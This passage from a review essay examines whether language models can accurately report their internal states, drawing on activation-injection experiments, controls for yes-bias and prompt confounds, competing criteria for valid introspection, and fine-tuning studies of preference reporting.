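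The last layers are part of how a model computes its answer, so a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 is not yet the model's answer, and its later fading does not show that the model knows about the injection and conceals it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest several possible causes of the fading, including training that discourages claims of unusual abilities, but did not test them. The gate features in Gemma could have a similar role, though nobody has looked for them in this model.

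The wording of the prompt can help the signal reach the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added to the prompt a document explaining how a model can access its earlier activations, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9% after an injection, compared with 0.8% without an injection. A document of similar length about the history of human introspection helped much less.

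No prompt worked best in every case. Meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84%, when the researchers asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" without saying what they had done. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. A model's failure to report under one prompt is therefore weak evidence that it cannot report.

### A bias towards "yes"

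An injection could make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed that this effect fully explains one apparent success. They injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much the score of "YES" rose relative to "NO". When they counted any rise as a detection, the model reached 97.3% accuracy at the first layer.

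They then injected the same vectors while asking questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" and subtracted one shift from the other:

net signal = shift for the injection question − shift for the control question

At the first layer and the highest strength, the difference between the two shifts was 3.19 − 3.22 = −0.03. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the difference averaged −0.01, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. The model normally favoured "NO" by 3.96, so a shift of 3.19 was too small to change its typical answer.

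The same bias does not explain every result. Lindsey found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions in Opus 4.1, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that answers to clear factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 points. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily and steered the model from the first towards the second, then in the opposite direction. In 23.3% of pairs, both directions triggered detection. If the model were only responding to a "yes" direction, one of the two should have made "yes" less likely.

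A bias can also be specific to strange questions about the model. Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen3-235B whether it detected an injection in another model, and at many layers it said "yes" as often as when asked about itself. At one of the layers where the two rates differed, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. It claimed to detect a thought in itself more often than that, so the bias explains some, but not all, of those claims at that layer.

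Zou and colleagues' fixed-text task answers this objection. A general push towards reporting something could make a model name a position more often, but it couldn't make the model pick the right one out of ten. Hahami and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking Llama 3.1 8B which of ten sentences they had altered. It was right in up to 88% of trials when they injected at an early layer, but performed at chance when they injected beyond about the eighth. So although the model failed the yes-or-no test, it could use information about its own activations when asked for a location.

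### Detecting a change without identifying it

A model may notice that something has changed and then guess what it was. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by injecting 821 concepts into models. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections but correctly named at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Llama 3.1 405B's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it.

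Lederman and Mahowald then tried to change identification without changing detection. In one experiment, they stopped steering at the end of the prompt. Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the correct concept much less often when the steering was applied at later layers. This suggests that steering during the answer produces many of the correct names by making those words more likely. The timing of the guesses fits this explanation. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones appeared after 15 to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

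Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have evidence that the injected content can influence an answer after the steering stops. They listed nine concepts in a shuffled order and read the model's preferred number from a late layer. The vector could not have favoured the right number directly, because the numbering changed from trial to trial. The best prompt gave 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The readout identified "programming" almost every time, but never "cats" or "bread".

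Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as an injected thought. Both results are compatible with the model detecting a change and identifying the concept by separate routes, as Macar and colleagues found in Gemma. A model might select "programming" from a list because that concept is still active, without connecting it to the change it has detected.

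The fixed-text task does not settle this question because the model never has to say what the concept was. The task's random-vector control shows that detection can depend on the direction of the injected vector, but a model could detect some directions and not others without being able to say what they represent.

### Prompts that models mistake for injections

In Lindsey's experiment, the trials with an injection are also the trials in which the model's state is unusual, so an accurate answer could reflect either the injection or just the unusual state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) separates the two by adding a condition that changes only the prompt, without directly altering the activations. The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

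When Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they rarely claimed an injection in ordinary trials and often reported real injections, as Claude had. But they also reported injections in many trials where only the prompt had been manipulated. Singh and colleagues then added prompt manipulation as a third choice. With three choices, Llama performed near chance and favoured the injection answer, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two choices and failed with three.

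These models may be detecting that something is unusual without identifying what caused it. With only two choices, the mistake is understandable, because the prompt does make the concept prominent in the model's activations and "nothing" would also be a poor description. The failure with three choices is harder to explain, because the model could read the instruction about the obsession in the text.

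In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say what word it was thinking about. All the Claude models performed well above chance on both tasks, so they could distinguish the injected word from the text. However, the experiment did not require them to decide whether the concept came from a prompt or a researcher.

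The fixed-text task answers only part of Singh and colleagues' objection. Because the text is the same with and without an injection, a correct answer about the position must come from the altered activations. But the model could find the position by detecting that one word's activation is unusual, whatever the cause. Zou and colleagues accept this, and regard detecting an internal anomaly as a form of introspection if the report depends on it in the right way.

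One control replaced listed words, but this is a weak test of whether a model would confuse the two causes. The list already consists of loosely related words, so one more may not look unusual. A closer test would leave the activations alone and use the prompt to make one of the ten words stand out, for example by telling the model that it is obsessed with the word labelled 6. If the model then answered "6" instead of "none", its reports in this task would have the same fault as those in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

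## What counts as a valid report

A model can sometimes detect that someone has altered its activations without being able to say what they added. Whether its answer counts as a valid report depends on what a report is supposed to do. Psychologists disagreed about this for human reports long before language models existed.

### Thoughts without images

From 1901, Oswald Külpe's colleagues and students at the University of Würzburg gave people short mental tasks and asked them to describe what had gone through their minds. Karl Marbe had them lift two weights and judge which was heavier. They noticed sensations and images, but nothing that seemed to make up the judgement itself. In later experiments, people described understanding a question, or being about to answer it, with no picture or word in mind. The Würzburg psychologists concluded that some thoughts contain no images.

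Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, believed that all thought consists of sensations, images and feelings. His trained observers reported faint images and muscular sensations in similar tasks. He argued that the Würzburg observers had overlooked these, or had described what they were thinking about instead of the experience of thinking. Each laboratory could dismiss the other's observers as badly trained, because neither could measure a thought except through the observer's report. When John Watson called on psychologists to abandon introspection in 1913, he cited imageless thought as one of the questions it had failed to settle.

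Researchers who study language models are better placed, because they can record activations without relying on the model's report. They still have to decide how a report must relate to those activations to be valid.

### Reporting a thought and explaining it

People's explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which researchers changed people's behaviour or opinions and then asked them about it. In one, by Bem and McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to do so moved towards the position they had defended. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, unaware that they had changed their minds. A control group remembered their earlier opinions accurately.

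Nisbett and Wilson propose that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it. If the real cause is also a plausible one, the explanation is correct, but only incidentally. Gemini described writing its elephant poem the way a person plausibly would, so its account could also be correct only incidentally. An accurate explanation alone does not show that whoever gave it observed the process it describes.

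In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that many inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never paid attention to, which forced them to infer an answer. They argue that people can report what they are attending to, and classify reports by what has to happen before the person speaks.

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person says them aloud.
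- At Level 2, the thought has some other form, such as a picture, and the person recodes it into words.
- At Level 3, the person has to filter, infer or explain. Drivers who report only the traffic hazards they notice are filtering, and people who give reasons for a choice are usually inferring.

On this account, putting thoughts into words changes the thinking only when the instructions require information the person would not otherwise have attended to.

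Describing a pre-verbal state is a Level 2 report, because the content exists in another form and the model has to put it into words. Repeating "GALAXY" from hidden reasoning is Level 1. Answering "Why did you think of soccer?" is Level 3, because it requires an explanation. A happiness rating is probably Level 3 too, unless the model has been tracking its mood.

The classification is harder to apply to models because researchers haven't agreed on what counts as attending to something inside a network. One candidate test is whether the content is in the J-space. In the line-length experiment, the character count entered the J-space only when the question required it, so reporting the count would be Level 3 by this test. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that a Level 3 report can be accurate.

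Recoding can also add something. Ericsson and Simon cite evidence that people describe non-verbal things to themselves in a compact, private shorthand, and need further processing to find words others would understand. Peter Smagorinsky argued further that speaking brings thinking to "a new level of articulation". Ericsson and Simon replied in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (1998) that thinking aloud is different from describing or explaining one's thoughts to somebody. A user who questions a chatbot is asking for a description addressed to another person, so Smagorinsky's concern applies even if thinking aloud doesn't change the thinking.

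### A causal link, or an advantage over outsiders

Comșa and Shanahan set the most permissive standard for models, requiring only that a report be accurate and that it be causally linked to the state it describes. They chose this "lightweight" definition because philosophers disagree about whether even people have direct access to their own minds. On some accounts, people understand themselves by the same kind of reasoning they use to understand others.

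In their positive example, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low setting, Gemini described its recent answers as consistent and accurate, and correctly concluded that the setting was "relatively low". They count this as minimal introspection because the setting had influenced the text, which in turn had influenced the answer.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and says they have a fever, the report is accurate and the fever caused it, but this is not introspection, because anyone else could have read the thermometer equally well. By contrast, *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out that you can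 tell you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from outward signs.

Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access. A system introspects if it obtains information about its internal states by a process satisfying

reliability of the process > reliability of any outside method that costs no more computation

The outside method must be available to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. The model's process need not be perfect, as long as it is better than what an outsider could do with the same effort. Song and colleagues care about this advantage because there is no benefit in asking a model that can report only what an external evaluator could work out just as easily.

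The researchers tested the temperature example on four GPT and Gemini models, asking each to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge its own temperature. The models almost always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and none did better than chance.

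These reports are no more accurate than chance, so they also fail Comșa and Shanahan's standard. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model can access its own activations, because temperature acts outside the network and the model can only infer it from text.

An earlier study used information that the network does contain. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took pairs of sentences that differ in grammaticality and measured a model's preference directly from the probabilities it assigns to them:

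direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. This comparison can mislead, because a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model. The researchers included models that differed only in their random starting weights, and controlled for similarity across all 21 models. They found no additional advantage for a model judging itself. A model's answers agreed only weakly with its own probabilities, even though both usually favored the grammatical sentence.

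Binder and colleagues found more favourable evidence. They fine-tuned models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, and found that each model predicted these features better than a different model trained on the same behaviour did. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews both lines of work, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

Taken literally, the definition also implies that no openly released model has privileged access to anything. In ordinary use, the text completely determines a model's activations, so someone with a copy of the model could ask the copy the same question, using the same amount of computation, and get an equally reliable answer. The condition about special knowledge may exclude people with a copy. If it does, the standard measures a model's advantage over someone who sees only the text, as most users do.

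### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspective awareness.

1. Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so it would change if the state did. A model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training, without examining anything.
3. Internality: the influence does not pass through the model's earlier output. A model that reads its own strange answers and infers that a user has tricked it into breaking its rules fails this condition.
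4. Metacognitive representation: the description comes from a representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and is not just a translation of the state into words.

The temperature report in Comșa and Shanahan's example is accurate and grounded but fails the internality condition. Injection experiments can test the first three conditions, but Lindsey acknowledges that they do not directly demonstrate the fourth.

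A model's answers about injected thoughts provide some indirect evidence that it can detect its own internal states. A model steered towards "love" can write the word without recognising anything. But when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought, it has to register something about the state to answer "yes" after an injection and "no" otherwise, even if only that the state is unusual.

Ericsson and Simon would give less weight to a bare "yes". They note that a person who claims to have solved a problem by using subgoals could easily say so without remembering any. The claim is more credible if the person immediately names specific subgoals that are consistent with other evidence of how they solved the problem. In Lindsey's experiment, a bare "yes" is useful mainly because the control trials show how often the model says it when nobody has injected anything.

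### Predicting a model's activations from the input

Lindsey's internality condition excludes clues in the model's own output, but the prompt can also reveal the model's likely internal state. Singh and colleagues show how this can produce apparent self-knowledge.

A later study re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, who gave models sentences about everyday actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". Each sentence had a label computed from the model's own activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model had to predict the labels of new sentences, and its accuracy was well above chance. This appeared to show that the model could inspect its activations.

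In one version, the labels came from a probe for whether an action was morally wrong. A model could do well by noticing that the labels followed the morality of the sentences. Singh and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on randomly shuffled labels. This probe still defines a direction in the activations, so a model that could read its own activations should be able to learn the new labels. But accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always giving the more common answer.

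In another version, the labels came from the direction along which the activations varied most. Here, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the input vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples, these classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy.

An experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had a similar result. The prompt contradicted a fact the model knew, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome, and the model had to predict which of three groups its internal conflict fell into. Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right in 42–54% of cases. Classifiers that received only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right in 50–57%.

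These controls do not prove that the models ignored their activations, because a model could use them and still do no better than a classifier that reads the input. The shuffled direction may also be unusually hard to detect, because it represents nothing the model needs. But a correct prediction that someone could make from the words alone is not evidence of privileged access.

For Singh and colleagues, privileged access is also not enough. A language model computes everything from its activations, including the sentiment of a film review, but sentiment analysis does not count as introspection. They therefore require second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from representations of other representations. For example, the report "My answer was a guess" would have to come from a representation of the answer as a guess.

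They compare this to reflection in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, whereas a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Accurate reports cannot establish that a model is reflective in this sense. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own states. Singh and colleagues therefore think behavioural tests need support from evidence about the network's internal organisation, and that even success in their own test, which added prompts that mimic an injection, would not have been sufficient.

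### Is a direct translation a valid report?

The requirement for a metacognitive representation conflicts with what people usually want when they ask about a pre-verbal state. Suppose a user asks a model what is on its mind, and it answers "soccer". Lindsey's fourth criterion excludes this answer as a direct translation if the model's activations simply made the word likely. The answer qualifies if the model first represented "a thought about soccer" and answered from that, although the user reads the same word either way.

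The direct route may even be more faithful. Lindsey says the internal recognition might capture only one property of the original thought, such as its being out of place. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiments, models often detected an injection and then wrongly answered "apple". Such a model may have registered a fact about its own state, but its answer gives the user no information about the content. A model that writes the injected word because the vector favours it fails the criterion, even though it gets the content right.

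Ericsson and Simon prefer the opposite kind of report from Lindsey. They trust Level 2 reports because recoding adds little to what the person was already attending to. They are more cautious about reports that require people to observe or interpret their own processes, which is closer to what Lindsey requires.

A valid report should require more than translation, because every word a model writes translates some activation. If translation were enough, answering "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France would be a self-report. Translation also cannot support claims that go beyond naming a concept. A model that can only translate an activation into "soccer" cannot distinguish choosing soccer from remembering it from the prompt or imagining what someone else would choose. People overseeing a model often need such distinctions, for example to know whether it is considering a lie or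 just reading about one.

The argument against the requirement starts from how people know their own beliefs. Singh and colleagues mention Alex Byrne's view that a person can answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by considering whether it will rain, without examining the belief itself. If that counts as self-knowledge, it is unfair to exclude a model that answers a question about its state by using that state. Singh and colleagues accept that such accounts of introspection exist, and direct their criticism at the stronger claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their activations.

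A further representation can also introduce error, because it may misdescribe the state it is about. Testing whether a model has such a representation is also difficult. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that its models satisfy the criterion functionally, since information about an injection passes through attention heads that regulate whether the model reports anything. But a mechanism that suppresses or permits a report could work like the simple length rule, without representing the state as a state.

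Some J-lens readings look more like the representation Lindsey has in mind. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 concentrated on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the readings from its middle layers included "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking" and "imagery" as well as "fruit" and "orange". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* interprets this as representing both the act of imagining and what the model imagined. But the prompt had told the model to concentrate on something, so the words about thinking could also describe the instruction. Researchers could test this by removing those representations and checking whether the model still names the fruit but no longer says it was thinking of it.

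The dispute is easier to settle for a particular sentence than for reports in general. If a model is asked what its activations favour and answers "Soccer", the answer needs to be accurate and grounded, and direct translation can achieve both. "I notice that I am thinking about soccer" also claims that the model has recognised its own state, so it is reasonable to apply the fourth criterion to that sentence.

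### Does training reveal access or create it?

If a model gives accurate reports only after training, the training may have helped it express something it could already access, or built a new connection between the state and the words. The training could also have taught the model correct facts about itself, which it repeats without accessing any current state.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, studied this with preferences that nobody had put into words. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictional decision-makers, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, and a random weight between −100 and 100 determined how much each one counted. The decision-maker chose the option with the higher score:

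score = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, summing over the five attributes

Here xᵢ is the rescaled value of an attribute, such as ceiling height, and wᵢ is its weight. The models saw only the resulting choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked them how heavily they weighed each attribute and compared the answers with weights estimated from the models' choices. They then trained the models on examples of correct reports and tested them on other decision-makers.

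| Reports about | Correlation, GPT-4o | Correlation, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| New preferences, by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| New preferences, by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| New preferences, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Because the weights were random, common sense can't explain the reports about new preferences, and the original models' failure confirms this. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because no choice appeared in the same conversation. For comparison, the highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people reporting such weights is about 0.80.

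The last two rows concern choices for which the models had received no preference training. Training the models to report one set of preferences made them better at reporting another, so they learned more than particular answers. They may still have learned how to use the scale, or how to guess what a character would like. A different model might also guess well which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. Without a comparison to another model's guesses, the improvement does not establish privileged access.

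Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect at all. The fine-tuning on choices that gave the models their preferences might also have given them a tendency to describe those preferences accurately without introspection. Singh and colleagues similarly note that the reports could draw on stored self-knowledge.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a difference within the network. They trained Qwen3-32B on similar choices, without any examples of reports. Early in training, its choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later, the correlation had risen slightly for choices, to 0.92, and much more for reports, to 0.83, so the model learned to report accurately long after it had learned to choose.

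The researchers then removed the trained changes one layer after another. In the later version, the layers that mattered for the preferences were five or six layers earlier. This fits the fact that information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A preference that first appears in a late layer can still determine a choice between A and B, but it may come too late for the layers that would put it into words.

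To test this explanation, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. Its reports became considerably more accurate, although they had stayed inaccurate when all 40 layers were trained. The model therefore seems to have already had the ability to put a preference into words, and training made the preference available to that ability. This supports the idea that training can reveal access. It also shows that a model can have a preference and act on it consistently while being unable to report it.

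Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a sign of grounding that does not require understanding the report. They trained further adapters on top of the early and late versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, each to learn one new character's preferences. They then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. If the same parts contribute to both, the preference that produces the choice probably also produces the report. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contributions are identical, the average similarity was 0.34 for 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 for 32 inaccurate ones.

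Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both accurate and inaccurate reporters. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one job and tested it on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

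The method separates the two groups on average, but the groups' scores overlap, so it can't reliably classify a single model. An accurate reporter with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right for reasons unrelated to the choices. Nisbett and Wilson attributed people's correct explanations to the same kind of coincidence. The experiment covers simple preferences in adapters, so it is uncertain whether the same sign would appear for a mood or an unspoken plan.

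Other trained reports look more like new connections. Ferrara's adapters named the injected states they had learned to name and almost never named others. A report that depends on new training can still be valid. People also learn from others which words to use for their feelings, and nobody considers their reports invalid because of it. Whether a trained model is reporting its current state depends on whether the connection works now, however it arose. But success after training is much weaker evidence that ordinary models can report their states.

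### Four reports compared

The standards give different verdicts on reports that look similar. The table considers four examples, using the strongest evidence for each.

| Report | Is it accurate? | Does the state cause it? | Does it use information missing from the text? | Does the model represent the state as its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sport, named on request | Yes | Yes | Yes, after a swap | Not shown |
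| "I have a secret word", with no private notes | Usually not, as a claim about a fixed word | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| A happiness rating | Weakly | Yes for the state during the question, mostly not for the state before it | Some, under steering | Not shown |
| A stream-of-consciousness narration | Unknown | Not shown for the states it describes | Not shown | Not shown |

The named sport meets Comșa and Shanahan's standard most clearly. Swapping soccer for rugby inside the model changed its answer while the text stayed the same, so the answer also depends on information that a reader lacks. In ordinary use, though, a reader who knows that the model tends to say "soccer" could predict the answer just as well. The answer could be a direct translation of the internal state into words, so it does not satisfy Lindsey's fourth criterion or the second-order requirement.

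A model that claims to have a secret word in mind may have one at first. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes seven prompts that asked Claude to think of an item and keep it secret for the moment. The answer Claude later gave was usually already at or near the top of the J-lens while it was still reading the request. This was typically not true of the same model before assistant training. But seven prompts are few, and nobody tested whether the model would still make the claim if the item were removed. In the hangman games, a model often fails to keep the same word in later turns.

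### Narrating a stream of consciousness

Narration is the hardest case to assess, because a model can write pages about its experience without making a claim anyone can check. To examine what such writing depends on, Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, to narrate their stream of consciousness. At each token position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions from layers 38 to 54, the first third of the workspace. They kept any direction whose word was among the most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting words the models were about to write.

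Another model scored each response on whether it used experiential language, which describes feelings or sensations. Removing the J-space content greatly reduced this score in all three models. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently about its own processing, but in a detached, mechanical way. Other changes of the same size left the score close to normal. A fourth model, Haiku 4.5, became incoherent before its style changed.

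Before the intervention, the J-space contained many words about having thoughts and feelings. "Thinking" was among the ten highest-ranked words in 58% of position and layer combinations, "feeling" in 17% and "conscious" in 7%. These words were much less common among the tokens the model was likely to write at the same positions. The narration therefore relies on internal content that does not simply show up in its wording.

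The researchers then asked the models to describe other people's experiences, such as opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. Removing the J-space content had the same effect. The descriptions were still detailed and about the person, but they read like logs of events. Short stories also lost much of their experiential language, but their quality fell only slightly.

A narration that depends on the J-space is more than a fixed script, because it is connected to something inside the model. But the same content supports descriptions of imaginary people, so the effect on self-description is not evidence that the model is reporting its own experience. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space is only weakly tied to the assistant's point of view. The result also does not show that the narration is false. People may well use the same concepts to describe their own feelings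 and other people's, and losing those concepts would flatten both kinds of description.

The removed directions make words more likely at many later positions, so some of the effect may come from directly suppressing words about experience. Leaving out the most likely next tokens reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

A more specific test would be to change one state, such as calm, and check whether the model's account of itself changes while its account of someone else stays the same. In Ferrara's short-answer version of this comparison, strongly steered Llama named pain as often when judging someone else as when reporting on itself.
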